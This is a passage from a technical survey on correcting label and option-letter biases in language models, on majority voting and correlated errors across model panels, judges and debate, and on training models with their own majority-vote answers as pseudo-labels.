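5. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1. "Positive" now has 0.39 and "negative" 0.61, so the label flips.

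In symbols, the corrected probability of label y for input x is

q(y) ∝ p(y | x, C) / p(y | x₀, C)

where C is the rest of the prompt and x₀ is the content-free input. With two labels, this only moves the threshold, here from 50% to 70%. The correction never changes which of two reviews the model rates as more positive, so it can't help a model that ranks reviews badly.

The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with four examples in the prompt. The figures in brackets are standard deviations, in percentage points, over five sets of examples.

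| Task | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews (news topics) | 61.0% (10.9) | 85.9% (1.3) |
| TREC (question types) | 60.2% (7.6) | 69.7% (1.4) |
| CB (entailment) | 45.2% (19.4) | 60.7% (6.7) |
| RTE (entailment) | 58.7% (11.9) | 60.4% (8.1) |
| DBPedia (article topics) | 84.6% (5.8) | 86.9% (4.0) |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 93.6% (3.3) | 94.3% (1.0) |

The spread narrowed in all six cases, though not in every test of the smaller model. Accuracy also depended on the content-free input. On SST-2, the small model scored 66.5% without correction, 74.2% with "N/A" and 69.1% with the word "the". Averaging over "N/A", a mask marker and an empty string gave 79.0%, and Zhao and colleagues used this average in their main experiments.

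### Better estimates of the skew

Later methods mostly change what the probabilities are divided by. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, looked at questions whose options are phrases instead of fixed labels. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". The phrase is rare, and much of the probability goes to "bathtub", which isn't on the list. Their method scores each option y by how much more probable the question x makes it:

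score(y) = P(y | x) / P(y | stub)

One correction divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a stub, a short text that fits any question of the same kind, such as "the answer is:". The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information between question and answer. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.001 after the question and 0.00001 after the stub, while "puddle" has 0.002 and 0.0005. "Puddle" is more probable after the question, but the correction selects "whirlpool bath" because its ratio is 100, compared with 4 for "puddle".

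With the largest GPT-3, this raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 61.0% to 66.7% but lowered it on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 73.5% to 63.3%. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation of a passage, accuracy was 53.5%, compared with 77.2% for choosing the option with the highest average log-probability per token.

Another problem is that the subject of a task can favour one label. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-J random words drawn from a set of tweets and asked whether the result was hateful. The model gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, although random English words produced no such preference. "N/A" can't reveal a skew of this kind. Their domain-context calibration therefore divides by the average over 20 random texts made of words from the task itself:

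p̄(y) = (1/20) Σⱼ p(y | random textⱼ, C)

With eight examples in the prompt, this raised GPT-J's average F1 score on three sets of tweets from 50.8 to 64.2, while contextual calibration lowered it to 48.4. With no examples, contextual calibration lowered the score from 56.0 to 30.9.

Random words also fail on tasks that compare two texts. In QNLI, the model has to decide whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", the model may treat them as a matching pair, so the input is no longer neutral. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, suspect that random words create accidental connections of the same sort. They estimate the skew from M real, unlabelled inputs instead:

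p̄(y) = (1/M) Σᵢ p(y | xᵢ, C)

Dividing by this average takes no extra calls, because the model has to process those inputs anyway. About ten inputs give most of the benefit, and a running average can refine the estimate as more arrive. The table shows accuracy for two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 with one example per label.

| Correction | QNLI, small model | 13 tasks, small model | 13 tasks, large model |
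|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 66.2% | 75.2% |
| Contextual | 56.9% | 62.4% | 77.8% |
| Domain-context | 65.6% | 65.0% | 76.9% |
| Batch | 82.5% | 74.4% | 81.1% |

Batch Calibration also made accuracy depend less on the choice of label names. When Zhou and colleagues used pairs of emoji as the labels for RTE, accuracy was 65–69% without the correction and 83–84% with it.

### Preferences for option letters

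Models often favour some answer letters over others in multiple-choice questions. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested Llama 30B on 1,000 questions with the right answers spread evenly over the letters. It chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. On the full MMLU benchmark, moving every right answer to A raised the model's accuracy from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%.

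Their method, PriDe, assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to the model's preference for the letter multiplied by its belief in the option shown there. The method asks a question once for each rotation of its n options, so that every option appears once under every letter. When the logarithms of a letter's probabilities are averaged over the rotations, the options contribute the same amount to every letter and cancel out. This leaves the preference for letter i:

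prior(i) ∝ exp[(1/n) Σ_I log P_I(i)]

where P_I(i) is the letter's probability when the options are in order I. Suppose a two-option question gives A a probability of 0.78 in one order and 0.39 in the other. The geometric means are 0.55 for A and 0.37 for B, so the prior is about 0.6 to 0.4.

PriDe does this for a small share of the questions, typically 5%, and averages the priors. For every other question, it queries the model once and divides the model's probabilities by the average prior. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) gives an example with a prior of 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each of B, C and D. If the model's probabilities for a new question are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, dividing produces 1.25, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so the answer changes from A to B.

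With four options, PriDe takes 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 = 1.15 times as much computation as asking each question once. Over 20 models on ARC-Challenge, it reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across letters by an average of 5.6 points and raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Averaging every question over four option orders reduced the standard deviation by 8.6 points and raised accuracy by 5.7 points, but took four times as much computation as asking once.

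*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) applies the same division to a bias towards well-known options. The strength of that bias varies by question, so the method trains a small predictor on questions with known answers.

### Conditions the corrections need

Batch Calibration can treat a real imbalance in the data as a skew in the model. Suppose an unbiased model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for every good review and 0.1 for every bad one, and 90% of the reviews in a batch are good. The average probability of "positive" is 0.82, so the correction raises the threshold for that label to 0.82. A mildly favourable review with a probability of 0.75 would then be labelled negative.

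This may explain some of the method's failures. When the prompt had no examples, the correction lowered the small PaLM 2's accuracy on CB from 85.7% to 67.9%. CB has three labels, and one is right for only 5 of the 56 test items. With one example per label, the uncorrected model scored only 45.7%, and the correction raised its accuracy to 78.2%.

*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) acknowledges that its own method and earlier ones assume labels are evenly distributed, which is often untrue of real data. Zhou and colleagues used a few labelled examples to choose how strongly to apply the correction, which raised average accuracy from 74.3% to 75.3%.

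The corrections also need a fixed list of possible answers, which an essay doesn't have. According to *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), most of them handle only labels that are a single token long. Zhao and colleagues did correct short extracted answers, such as the name of an airline, by adjusting only the first token, because the rest usually followed from it. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) tested a correction applied during generation in models that fill in text over several passes. The correction restored a reasonable balance of answers in only 4 of 96 test conditions.

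Reasoning causes a different problem because, as *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) explains, the answer probabilities after a chain of thought depend on the reasoning already written. Dividing the odds by 2.3, as contextual calibration would in the film-review example, doesn't change the answer when the odds are hundreds of millions to one, as they were in Bahuguna's tests. The preference may still affect the reasoning. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reason first, the standard deviation of its accuracy across answer letters fell only from 5.5 to 4.5 points on MMLU and stayed about the same on ARC-Challenge.

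Many commercial models don't provide answer probabilities. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini returned usable first-token probabilities, but the other closed services tested did not. A user can estimate the probabilities by sampling, as Zheng and colleagues did with 100 answers per prompt from GPT-3.5. This is expensive, and even with 100 answers, an estimate near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points.

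Some services let users add a fixed amount to a token's logit but don't show them the logit itself. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) shows that this is enough to move the threshold between two labels. In the film-review example, lowering the logit of "positive" by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, has the same effect as contextual calibration. The user must find the right amount, for instance by trying different values on a content-free input until the answer changes.

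### Tests on newer models

*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) retested the corrections on Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024. It used both the base model, which has only been pre-trained, and the version trained to follow instructions.

| Task | Version | Uncorrected | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI (reading, yes or no) | Base | 59.0% | 70.8% | 85.5% |
| bAbI | Instruct | 86.6% | 89.4% | 88.7% |
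| EWoK (everyday situations, yes or no) | Base | 65.9% | 72.5% | 71.9% |
| EWoK | Instruct | 75.0% | 75.7% | 74.3% |
| MMLU social science (four options) | Base | 69.7% | 55.7% | 69.7% |
| MMLU social science | Instruct | 72.6% | 71.6% | 73.1% |

The corrections helped the base model much more on yes-or-no questions, because its answers to those were more skewed. Its MMLU answers had little skew to remove, and contextual calibration added some. Before the correction, the model's answers to the social science questions were spread almost evenly over the letters. Afterwards, about 39% of them would have had to move to another letter to make the spread even.

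Bhatt and Ivanova also tried their own method, which resembles Batch Calibration but estimates the skew from 100 questions whose correct answers are split evenly among the answer options. It did about as well as Batch Calibration and usually left less skew.

A correction seldom works in a new setting. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in skew. Only 10% of transfers between models or prompts met this standard, and 22% of transfers between data sets did. Zheng and colleagues had found that letter preferences carried over reasonably well between school subjects, but they kept the model and prompt format the same and did not set a threshold for success. Re-estimating the skew takes little compute for a fixed prompt. It takes more for systems that choose new worked examples for every query, as *Surprise Calibration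 for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) points out. With three content-free inputs, each query would take four calls instead of one.

Even a correction that removes the overall preference may not make individual answers more stable. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks, mostly without reasoning, and asked each question once per rotation of its options. A model that always picks the same option then uses every letter equally often. Only questions on which its choice changes can make the letter counts uneven, so

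SD(f) = F × SD(g)

where f is the share of all answers that fall on each letter, F is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes, and g is the share of answers on each letter among those questions. If 40% of answers change and SD(g) is 0.05, the overall unevenness is 0.02. It is also 0.02 if only 10% change and SD(g) is 0.20.

Corrections such as PriDe mainly reduced SD(g), roughly halving how much accuracy depended on the letter of the right answer. The share of questions whose answers changed hardly fell. Combining each order with its reverse had a similar effect on accuracy and also removed about a third of the changes, partly because some questions now got the same wrong answer in both orders.

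If the model had the same letter preference on every question, dividing it out would have removed the changes too, so most of the instability must vary from question to question. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found something similar for rewording. On average, 54% of the variation in a model's results on individual examples came from how a particular wording interacted with a particular example. A correction that applies the same shift to every question can't remove this variation.

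A model's preference for certain answer letters may have little effect on its benchmark average and still affect individual answers. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoided option D, but moving the correct answers through all four positions barely changed their overall scores. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a question-answering system that chose D on 22 of 50 questions. Its developers asked each question in three option orders and took a majority vote, which raised accuracy on a separate set of questions from 85.4% to 90.2%, a gain of only two answers.

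## Voting across different models

A model that has learned something false will usually repeat it however the prompt is worded. Another model may have learned the right answer or a different wrong one, and either can help. Suppose Model 1 answers a question correctly 40% of the time, gives wrong answer A 50% of the time and wrong answer B 10% of the time. Model 2 is also right 40% of the time, but gives A 10% of the time and B 50%. A vote over many samples from either model alone returns a wrong answer. If half the samples come from each model, the right answer gets 40% of the votes and each wrong one gets 30%, so the right answer wins. If both models gave A most often, the combined vote would still return A.

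### How often models make the same mistake

Companies train their models with different methods and on partly different data, so the models should make some different errors. But much of the training text is the same, and a tempting wrong option can mislead models that have little else in common.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%. Fifteen models with the same accuracies but independent errors would have voted correctly about 98% of the time. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Models of similar ability answered most alike, even if they came from different companies. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, grouped with Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than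 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively know the answers, but the figure is weak evidence for this because fifteen independent random guesses at a four-option question include a right one 98.7% of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows how much the question format matters. At least one model was right on each of 79 multiple-choice questions from GPQA, but all the models failed on ten of them when the options were removed.

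Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured overlap on a larger scale. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Among 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard, the figures were 60% and 33%. On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a developer and sharing a basic design each raised the rate by about seven percentage points. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they shared neither. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this, since good models should all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong when the key is wrong.

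To calculate how far shared errors limit a vote, Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, give each voter a score

Z = √ρ W + √(1 − ρ) ε

where W is a random factor common to all the voters, ε is a random factor specific to each one, and ρ is the correlation between two voters' scores. Both factors have a standard normal distribution. A voter is right if Z is below a cutoff, chosen so that this happens with probability p. In an unlimited vote the individual factors average out. The majority is then wrong whenever W alone is large enough to push every voter's chance of being right below one half, which has probability

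Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If p is 0.8 and ρ is 0.6, the unlimited vote is wrong 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one voter.

Li and Hai estimated the correlations from 174,384 accept-or-reject votes by 28 models, which checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer programs and common misconceptions. Open models from different families had an average score correlation of about 0.6. At the correlations of the middle 90% of these pairs, the formula implies that a vote among unlimited voters, each 80% accurate, would leave 21–90% of a single voter's error. That range assumes equally accurate and equally correlated voters, which real panels don't have. Repeated samples from one model had a median correlation of 1.00, and a vote over three of them gained almost nothing. Different models therefore added more information than resampling did, but far less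 than independent voters would.

### Plain and weighted votes

A panel can also be less accurate than its best member because the other members are weaker. Language models on a panel often differ in accuracy, whereas the networks in a deep ensemble are about equally accurate.

Take a two-option question and three models with independent errors. The best model is right with probability p and the other two with probability q each. The vote differs from the best model only when both of the others disagree with it. They correct it with probability (1 − p)q² and wrongly overrule it with probability p(1 − q)². The vote is therefore better than the best model alone only if

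(q / (1 − q))² > p / (1 − p)

When three models vote and the best is right 90% of the time, the vote beats that model alone only if the other two are each right more than 75% of the time. With two 80% partners the vote is right 93% of the time, and with two 70% partners it is right only 87% of the time. If there are more than two options, the weaker models can outvote the best one only by agreeing on the same wrong answer, which is why the 87% figure for Colombian law matters.

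Chen tried all 455 three-model panels that could be formed from 15 models. On MMLU-Pro, the vote was on average ten percentage points less accurate than the panel's best member. On a mixture of easier benchmarks, it was two points less accurate.

Weighting each model's vote by the log odds that it is right, as in prompt ensembles, reduces this problem. Two 70%-accurate models can no longer overrule a 90%-accurate one, but three still can. If those three share a mistake, the vote wrongly counts it as three independent pieces of evidence.

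### ModelSwitch

ModelSwitch saves computation by consulting another model only when the first one's answers differ. Chen, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Truly Need So Many Samples?*, divide a fixed number of samples equally among the models and start with the strongest. If all its samples give the same answer, the system returns that answer. Otherwise it moves to the next model and repeats the check. If it reaches the last model, it takes a weighted vote over all the samples. The weights depend on each model's past performance and on how consistent its answers are. For example, if one model answers A three times and B twice, a second does the reverse, and a third answers C five times, a plain count gives a three-way tie, but the consistency weights make C the winner.

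With two models and a plain vote, stopping early never changes the result. If the first model gives the same answer in all eight samples, eight samples from the second can at most produce a tie, and ties go to the first model's answer.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small models from 2024. With a limit of 16 samples, it scored 79.7% on MathBench, a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.3% for 16 samples from Gemini alone. Across six benchmarks, it used 34% fewer samples than the limit. On MMLU-Pro, a three-model version with a limit of 15 samples scored 63.2%, compared with 53% for the best single model. But the single model answered only once, so this gap includes the usual gain from repeated sampling.

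The main weakness is that the system never queries the second model when the first is consistently wrong. A second model could help most with those errors because, as Tan and colleagues found, it often doesn't share them.

*Agreement Before Diversity* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related method that keeps the main model's answer if two more trusted samples confirm it, and otherwise replaces it with a combination of several models' answers. This works better than always combining answers only if the main model is more accurate than the combination on the questions where its answer is confirmed.

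### Mixture-of-Agents

Voting can't combine the best parts of several essays. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) introduced a method in which several models, called proposers, each write a response, and another model, the aggregator, reads them all and writes a new one. The system can repeat this in layers, with the models in each layer reading the previous layer's responses. A three-layer version with six open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, outperforming GPT-4o. In this benchmark, a GPT-4-based judge compares responses with reference answers written by GPT-4.

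Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, asked whether the proposers need to be different models. Their alternative, Self-MoA, gives the aggregator six responses from the strongest proposer. In a two-layer system it scored 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for six different models. The proposers' individual scores ranged from 25.4% to 53.1%, so mixing them lowered the average quality considerably. The original three-layer mixture scored almost as high as Self-MoA, but it used an extra layer of calls.

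Li and colleagues then varied the proposers and the sampling temperature on three benchmarks. Better proposers and more varied responses both improved the results, but quality mattered more. Even when two models had nearly equal accuracy on MMLU, using six responses from Llama 3.1 8B scored 71.3%, compared with 70.7% for three from each model. Mixing did better when the questions came from three fields and each model was strongest in one of them, but only by 0.35 percentage points. If the system knew each question's field, using the specialist for that field was better still.

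### Panels of model judges

Developers often use language models to grade other models' outputs, and a panel of judges is meant to cancel out individual biases. Errors that models share are a particular problem for this kind of grading. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as the answer key overstates the accuracy of weaker models because it marks their wrong answers as right when it makes the same mistakes.

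Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on four tasks. In three, the models judged what follows from a short text or what best explains it, and the right answer was the majority view of 100 people. In the fourth, RewardBench, they chose the better of two responses.

| Task | Majority vote of nine | Vote weighted by accuracy | Best judge | Effective number of votes |
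|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 72.2% | 71.8% | 2.2 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.5 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 2.0 |

The panel's unanimous verdicts on MNLI were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges of the same accuracy. Some of those "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the judges were no more independent on RewardBench, which has definite answers. Using only the best judge from each developer lowered the effective number of votes on MNLI to 1.9, as did asking the judges to reason first.

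Other panels show a similar pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open models were worth 3.5 independent judges, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

A panel that accepts or rejects proposals can improve its decisions by changing how many votes it requires. If accepting a faulty program does much more harm than rejecting a good one, a simple majority is too lenient. Li and Hai chose the threshold that minimised expected loss on half of their items and tested it on the other half. It reduced losses by 16% compared with majority voting. More than four-fifths of the reduction came from accounting for the difference in harm, and the rest from modelling correlations.

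### Debate

In a debate, several models or copies of one model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. After one or more rounds, the system usually takes a vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with a vote on the initial answers, using five copies of a model on seven benchmarks.

| Model | One answer | Vote without debate | Best debate method |
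|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

Voting did better with less computation, since it needed only the five initial answers, while the debates added at least two rounds of revisions. But Qwen's result depends heavily on two arithmetic benchmarks. On the other five, the same debate method averaged 1.3 percentage points higher than the vote. For Llama, voting was ahead on those five as well.

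Choi and colleagues explain the general pattern by treating each agent's confidence as a set of counts. Suppose an agent has six counts for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads an answer from a similar agent and adds one count for that answer. There is a 60% chance that its accuracy rises to 7/11 and a 40% chance that it falls to 6/11, so its expected accuracy stays at exactly 60%. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale.

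Discussion can make agents' answers more alike without changing their average accuracy, which reduces how much a vote can improve on a single agent. Five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68% of the time. If they debated until they all agreed and each was still right 60% of the time, the final vote would be right only 60% of the time.

This argument assumes that right answers are no more persuasive than wrong ones. If they tend to be more persuasive, debate can raise accuracy. Choi and colleagues tried to favour right answers by having agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority. With Qwen, this raised average accuracy after two rounds of debate from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below the plain vote.

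Mirzaei found that no debate between copies of a model reliably beat voting with the same number of tokens. Chen and colleagues tested both approaches on MMLU-Pro with 15 samples each. A debate between copies of GPT-4o mini scored 47.6%, and ModelSwitch, which uses voting, scored 63.2%, though ModelSwitch could also use two other models.

### Effective team size

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied how quickly extra agents become redundant. Their starting point is the formula for the effective number of votes, with r now measuring how far the agents' answers agree. They assume that r changes with the number of agents N as cN^(−β), which gives an effective team size of

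N_eff = N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

If β is 0, the team's effective size, measured in independent agents, can never exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, roughly in proportion to N^β. If β is 1 or more, it grows in proportion to N.

They also derive how discussion raises r. If each agent reads k other answers in each of τ rounds, and each reading removes a share α of the remaining disagreement, then

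r ≈ 1 − (1 − r₀)(1 − α)^(kτ)

where r₀ is the value before discussion. If r₀ is 0.5 and α is 0.1, three rounds with four answers each raise r to 0.86. For a team of 30, the effective size falls from 1.9 to 1.2.

When copies of Qwen2.5-7B debated, β was close to 0, and a team's effective size was at most about 1.2 agents on multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic problems. Thirty agents that revised their own answers without seeing anyone else's had an effective size of about six on GSM-Hard. Mixing Qwen, Llama and Ministral models raised the limit under debate to about 1.9 on MMLU questions and 2.9 on GSM-Hard. A formula fitted to teams of two, three and five predicted the effective size of larger teams, up to 30 agents, with an average error of 5–12% across three model families.

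A low effective team size isn't necessarily a problem, because it measures how much answers differ, not whether they are right. Thirty agents that always give the right answer have an effective size of one, while varied wrong answers raise the figure. Self-revision and debate differed much less in accuracy on GSM-Hard than in effective team size. Accuracy started at about 10% and rose by 18 percentage points when agents revised their own answers and by 16 when they debated. Showing agents answers to unrelated questions produced about the same effective team size as self-revision. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that the gain comes from having another attempt, not from what the other agents contribute.

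### When a mixed panel beats its best member

A vote can improve on the best model only on questions that the best model gets wrong and another model gets right. Chen found that the best of 67 models answered 83.6% of MATH-500 questions correctly and that all 67 were wrong on 5.2%, so choosing among their answers could add at most 11.2 percentage points. An aggregator that writes a new answer isn't bound by this limit.

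Low correlation between pairs of models doesn't guarantee that voting will improve accuracy. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time and every pair's errors are uncorrelated. The majority can be wrong 75% of the time if the number of wrong models is always zero or two, but only 25% of the time if it is always one or three. The reliable way to test whether voting helps is to run the whole panel on questions with known answers.

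Panels do best when their members are about equally accurate and fail on different questions. Chen selected six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% and compared votes among three of them with votes over three samples from the best one. The three-model votes were more accurate by an average of 2.7 percentage points. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more alike, the gain was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

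Choosing the panel after seeing the results can produce larger gains. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical reasoning, a vote of all 12 models scored 88.0%, while the best single model scored 88.3% at about a tenth of the cost. The best of the 495 possible four-model panels scored 89.4% at 3.1 times the cost of the best single model. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, the best five-model panel scored 92.5% and the best single model 90.0%. That panel included a model with only 0.8 billion parameters, which may have made errors unusually different from the other models' or may have been lucky on those questions. The researchers would need to test the panel on new questions to find out.

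A panel is more useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best. On Colombian law, the vote scored six percentage points below the best of the 15 models but ten above their average. On MNLI, Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% individually, and the panel scored 72.0%.

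## Training a model on its own majority-vote answers

Voting takes extra computation every time a model answers a question. Training can replace this with a one-time computation. The model answers each question in a training set several times, then learns to give the majority answer in a single sample. This resembles distilling an ensemble into one student, except that the teacher and student start as the same model. The method doesn't require known correct answers because it uses the majority answer as a pseudo-label, which training treats as correct even if it is wrong.

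### Three training methods

In 2022, Jiaxin Huang and colleagues used majority votes to choose examples for supervised fine-tuning. The model writes many chains of reasoning for each question, and training maximises the summed log-probability of those that reach the majority answer. The other chains are left out, so training does not directly penalise the answers they reached.

Self-Consistency Preference Optimization, which Archiki Prasad and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses both kinds of chain. It pairs a chain y⁺ that ends in a popular answer with a chain y⁻ that ends in a less popular one, and trains the model to prefer the first. The standard loss for such pairs, known as direct preference optimization (DPO), is

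−log σ(τ [log(p_θ(y⁺ | x) / p_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(p_θ(y⁻ | x) / p_ref(y⁻ | x))])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), p_ref is a fixed reference model, usually the model before training, and τ is a scaling constant. The loss falls as y⁺ gains probability relative to y⁻.

Methods like these typically ran for only one or a few rounds. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead used the vote as a reward for continuous reinforcement learning. Its method, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), gives each sample a reward of 1 if its answer matches the vote and 0 if it doesn't. The method takes a new vote at every step, so the pseudo-labels can change as the model learns. It is called "test-time" because it trains on the unlabelled test questions. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used the same reward, mostly on separate training questions.

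### One TTRL update

Suppose the model answers a question eight times. Five samples give 12, two give 15 and one gives 20. The vote returns 12, so the five matching samples each get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0.

Zuo and colleagues mainly used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each reward with the others for the same question:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

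The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each sample that answered 12 has an advantage of +0.77, and each of the others has −1.29. The update makes the tokens in the first five chains more probable and the tokens in the other three less probable, in proportion to these advantages. If all eight samples had agreed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

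If the right answer is 12, all eight rewards are correct. If it is 15, only the sample that answered 20 gets the correct reward, and the update pushes the model towards five wrong chains and away from the two right ones.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculated where such updates lead. If p is the probability of the majority answer and β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model, the best response to the reward is to raise p to

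p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, its probability rises from p = 0.625 to 0.82. A single gradient step makes only part of this change, but later steps continue in the same direction.

### TTRL's results

For each question, Zuo and colleagues drew 64 samples for the vote and trained on 32 of them. They trained separately on each benchmark, for 10 episodes on MATH-500 and 80 on AIME 2024. If an episode is one pass through the questions, each AIME question needed about 5,000 samples, which is a lot of compute for a question that nobody will ask again. The table gives the average accuracy of single samples before and after training.

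| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 28.6% → 48.9% | 32.7% → 73.0% | 24.9% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

The benchmarks included AMC, a set of 83 competition problems. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its voted answers to one benchmark also improved its scores on the others, so the model did more than memorise those answers. On MATH-500, its accuracy rose almost as fast as when the researchers trained it on the correct test answers.

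Some of the gain probably came from learning to finish an answer properly. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and 32.5% on the second-hardest, so difficulty was not its main problem. Its outputs on the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy rose to 71.2% on the easiest level and 58.7% on the second-hardest. A model that already stops cleanly and formats its answers well has less to gain from learning this.

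### How a model can outperform the vote it learned from

After Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on its own majority-vote answers to AMC problems, its single samples were more than 20 percentage points more accurate than a 16-sample vote by the original model. Learning only to imitate the original vote could not explain this gain, because it would at best match that vote's accuracy.

This is possible because training on one question can change the answer to another. Suppose the vote is right on questions A and B and wrong on C. Training on A and B may strengthen a method that also solves C, so that the model's most common answer to C becomes correct. He et al. observed transfer even when the reward mostly favoured wrong answers to the training problems. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on six problems, one at a time, rewarding confident outputs instead of agreement with a vote, and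 the model's answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right.

Zuo and colleagues also point out that later votes produce better labels because the model has improved by then. This may not matter much, since Shafayat and colleagues got similar accuracy when they took all the votes once, from the original model, and kept those labels throughout training.

A third explanation is that rewards can be right even when the pseudo-label is wrong. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote was initially right on only 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards matched those that the correct answers would have given. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most of them also differed from the wrong pseudo-label, so they correctly received a reward of zero. Zuo and colleagues call these correct rewards from wrong labels "lucky hits".

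The 92% figure overstates how useful the rewards are for training. If a model is right about 13% of the time, a reward function that always returned zero would be correct on the other 87% of its samples, but the model would learn nothing from it. On a question with a wrong pseudo-label, every positive reward goes to a wrong answer. Lucky hits limit the damage from such questions, but the useful training signal must come from questions where the vote is right or from transfer.

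The trained model can also fail on problems that the original vote solved. Wang and colleagues, who split a vote's error into systematic error and sampling error, measured this on MATH-500. After training, Llama 3.2 3B still solved about 90% of the problems that its original vote had solved, plus some new ones.

### When the most common answer is wrong

He and colleagues prove that repeated updates drive the probability of the initial majority answer to 1, assuming that the majority answer never changes and that each update raises its probability. The proof holds whether or not that answer is correct. If it is wrong, the probability of a correct answer falls to 0, even though the original model sometimes answered correctly.

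Their experiments on single problems mostly followed this pattern. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 problems separately, using the same confidence-based reward as in the transfer test. On 22 of them, training increased the model's confidence in its existing answer, whether right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

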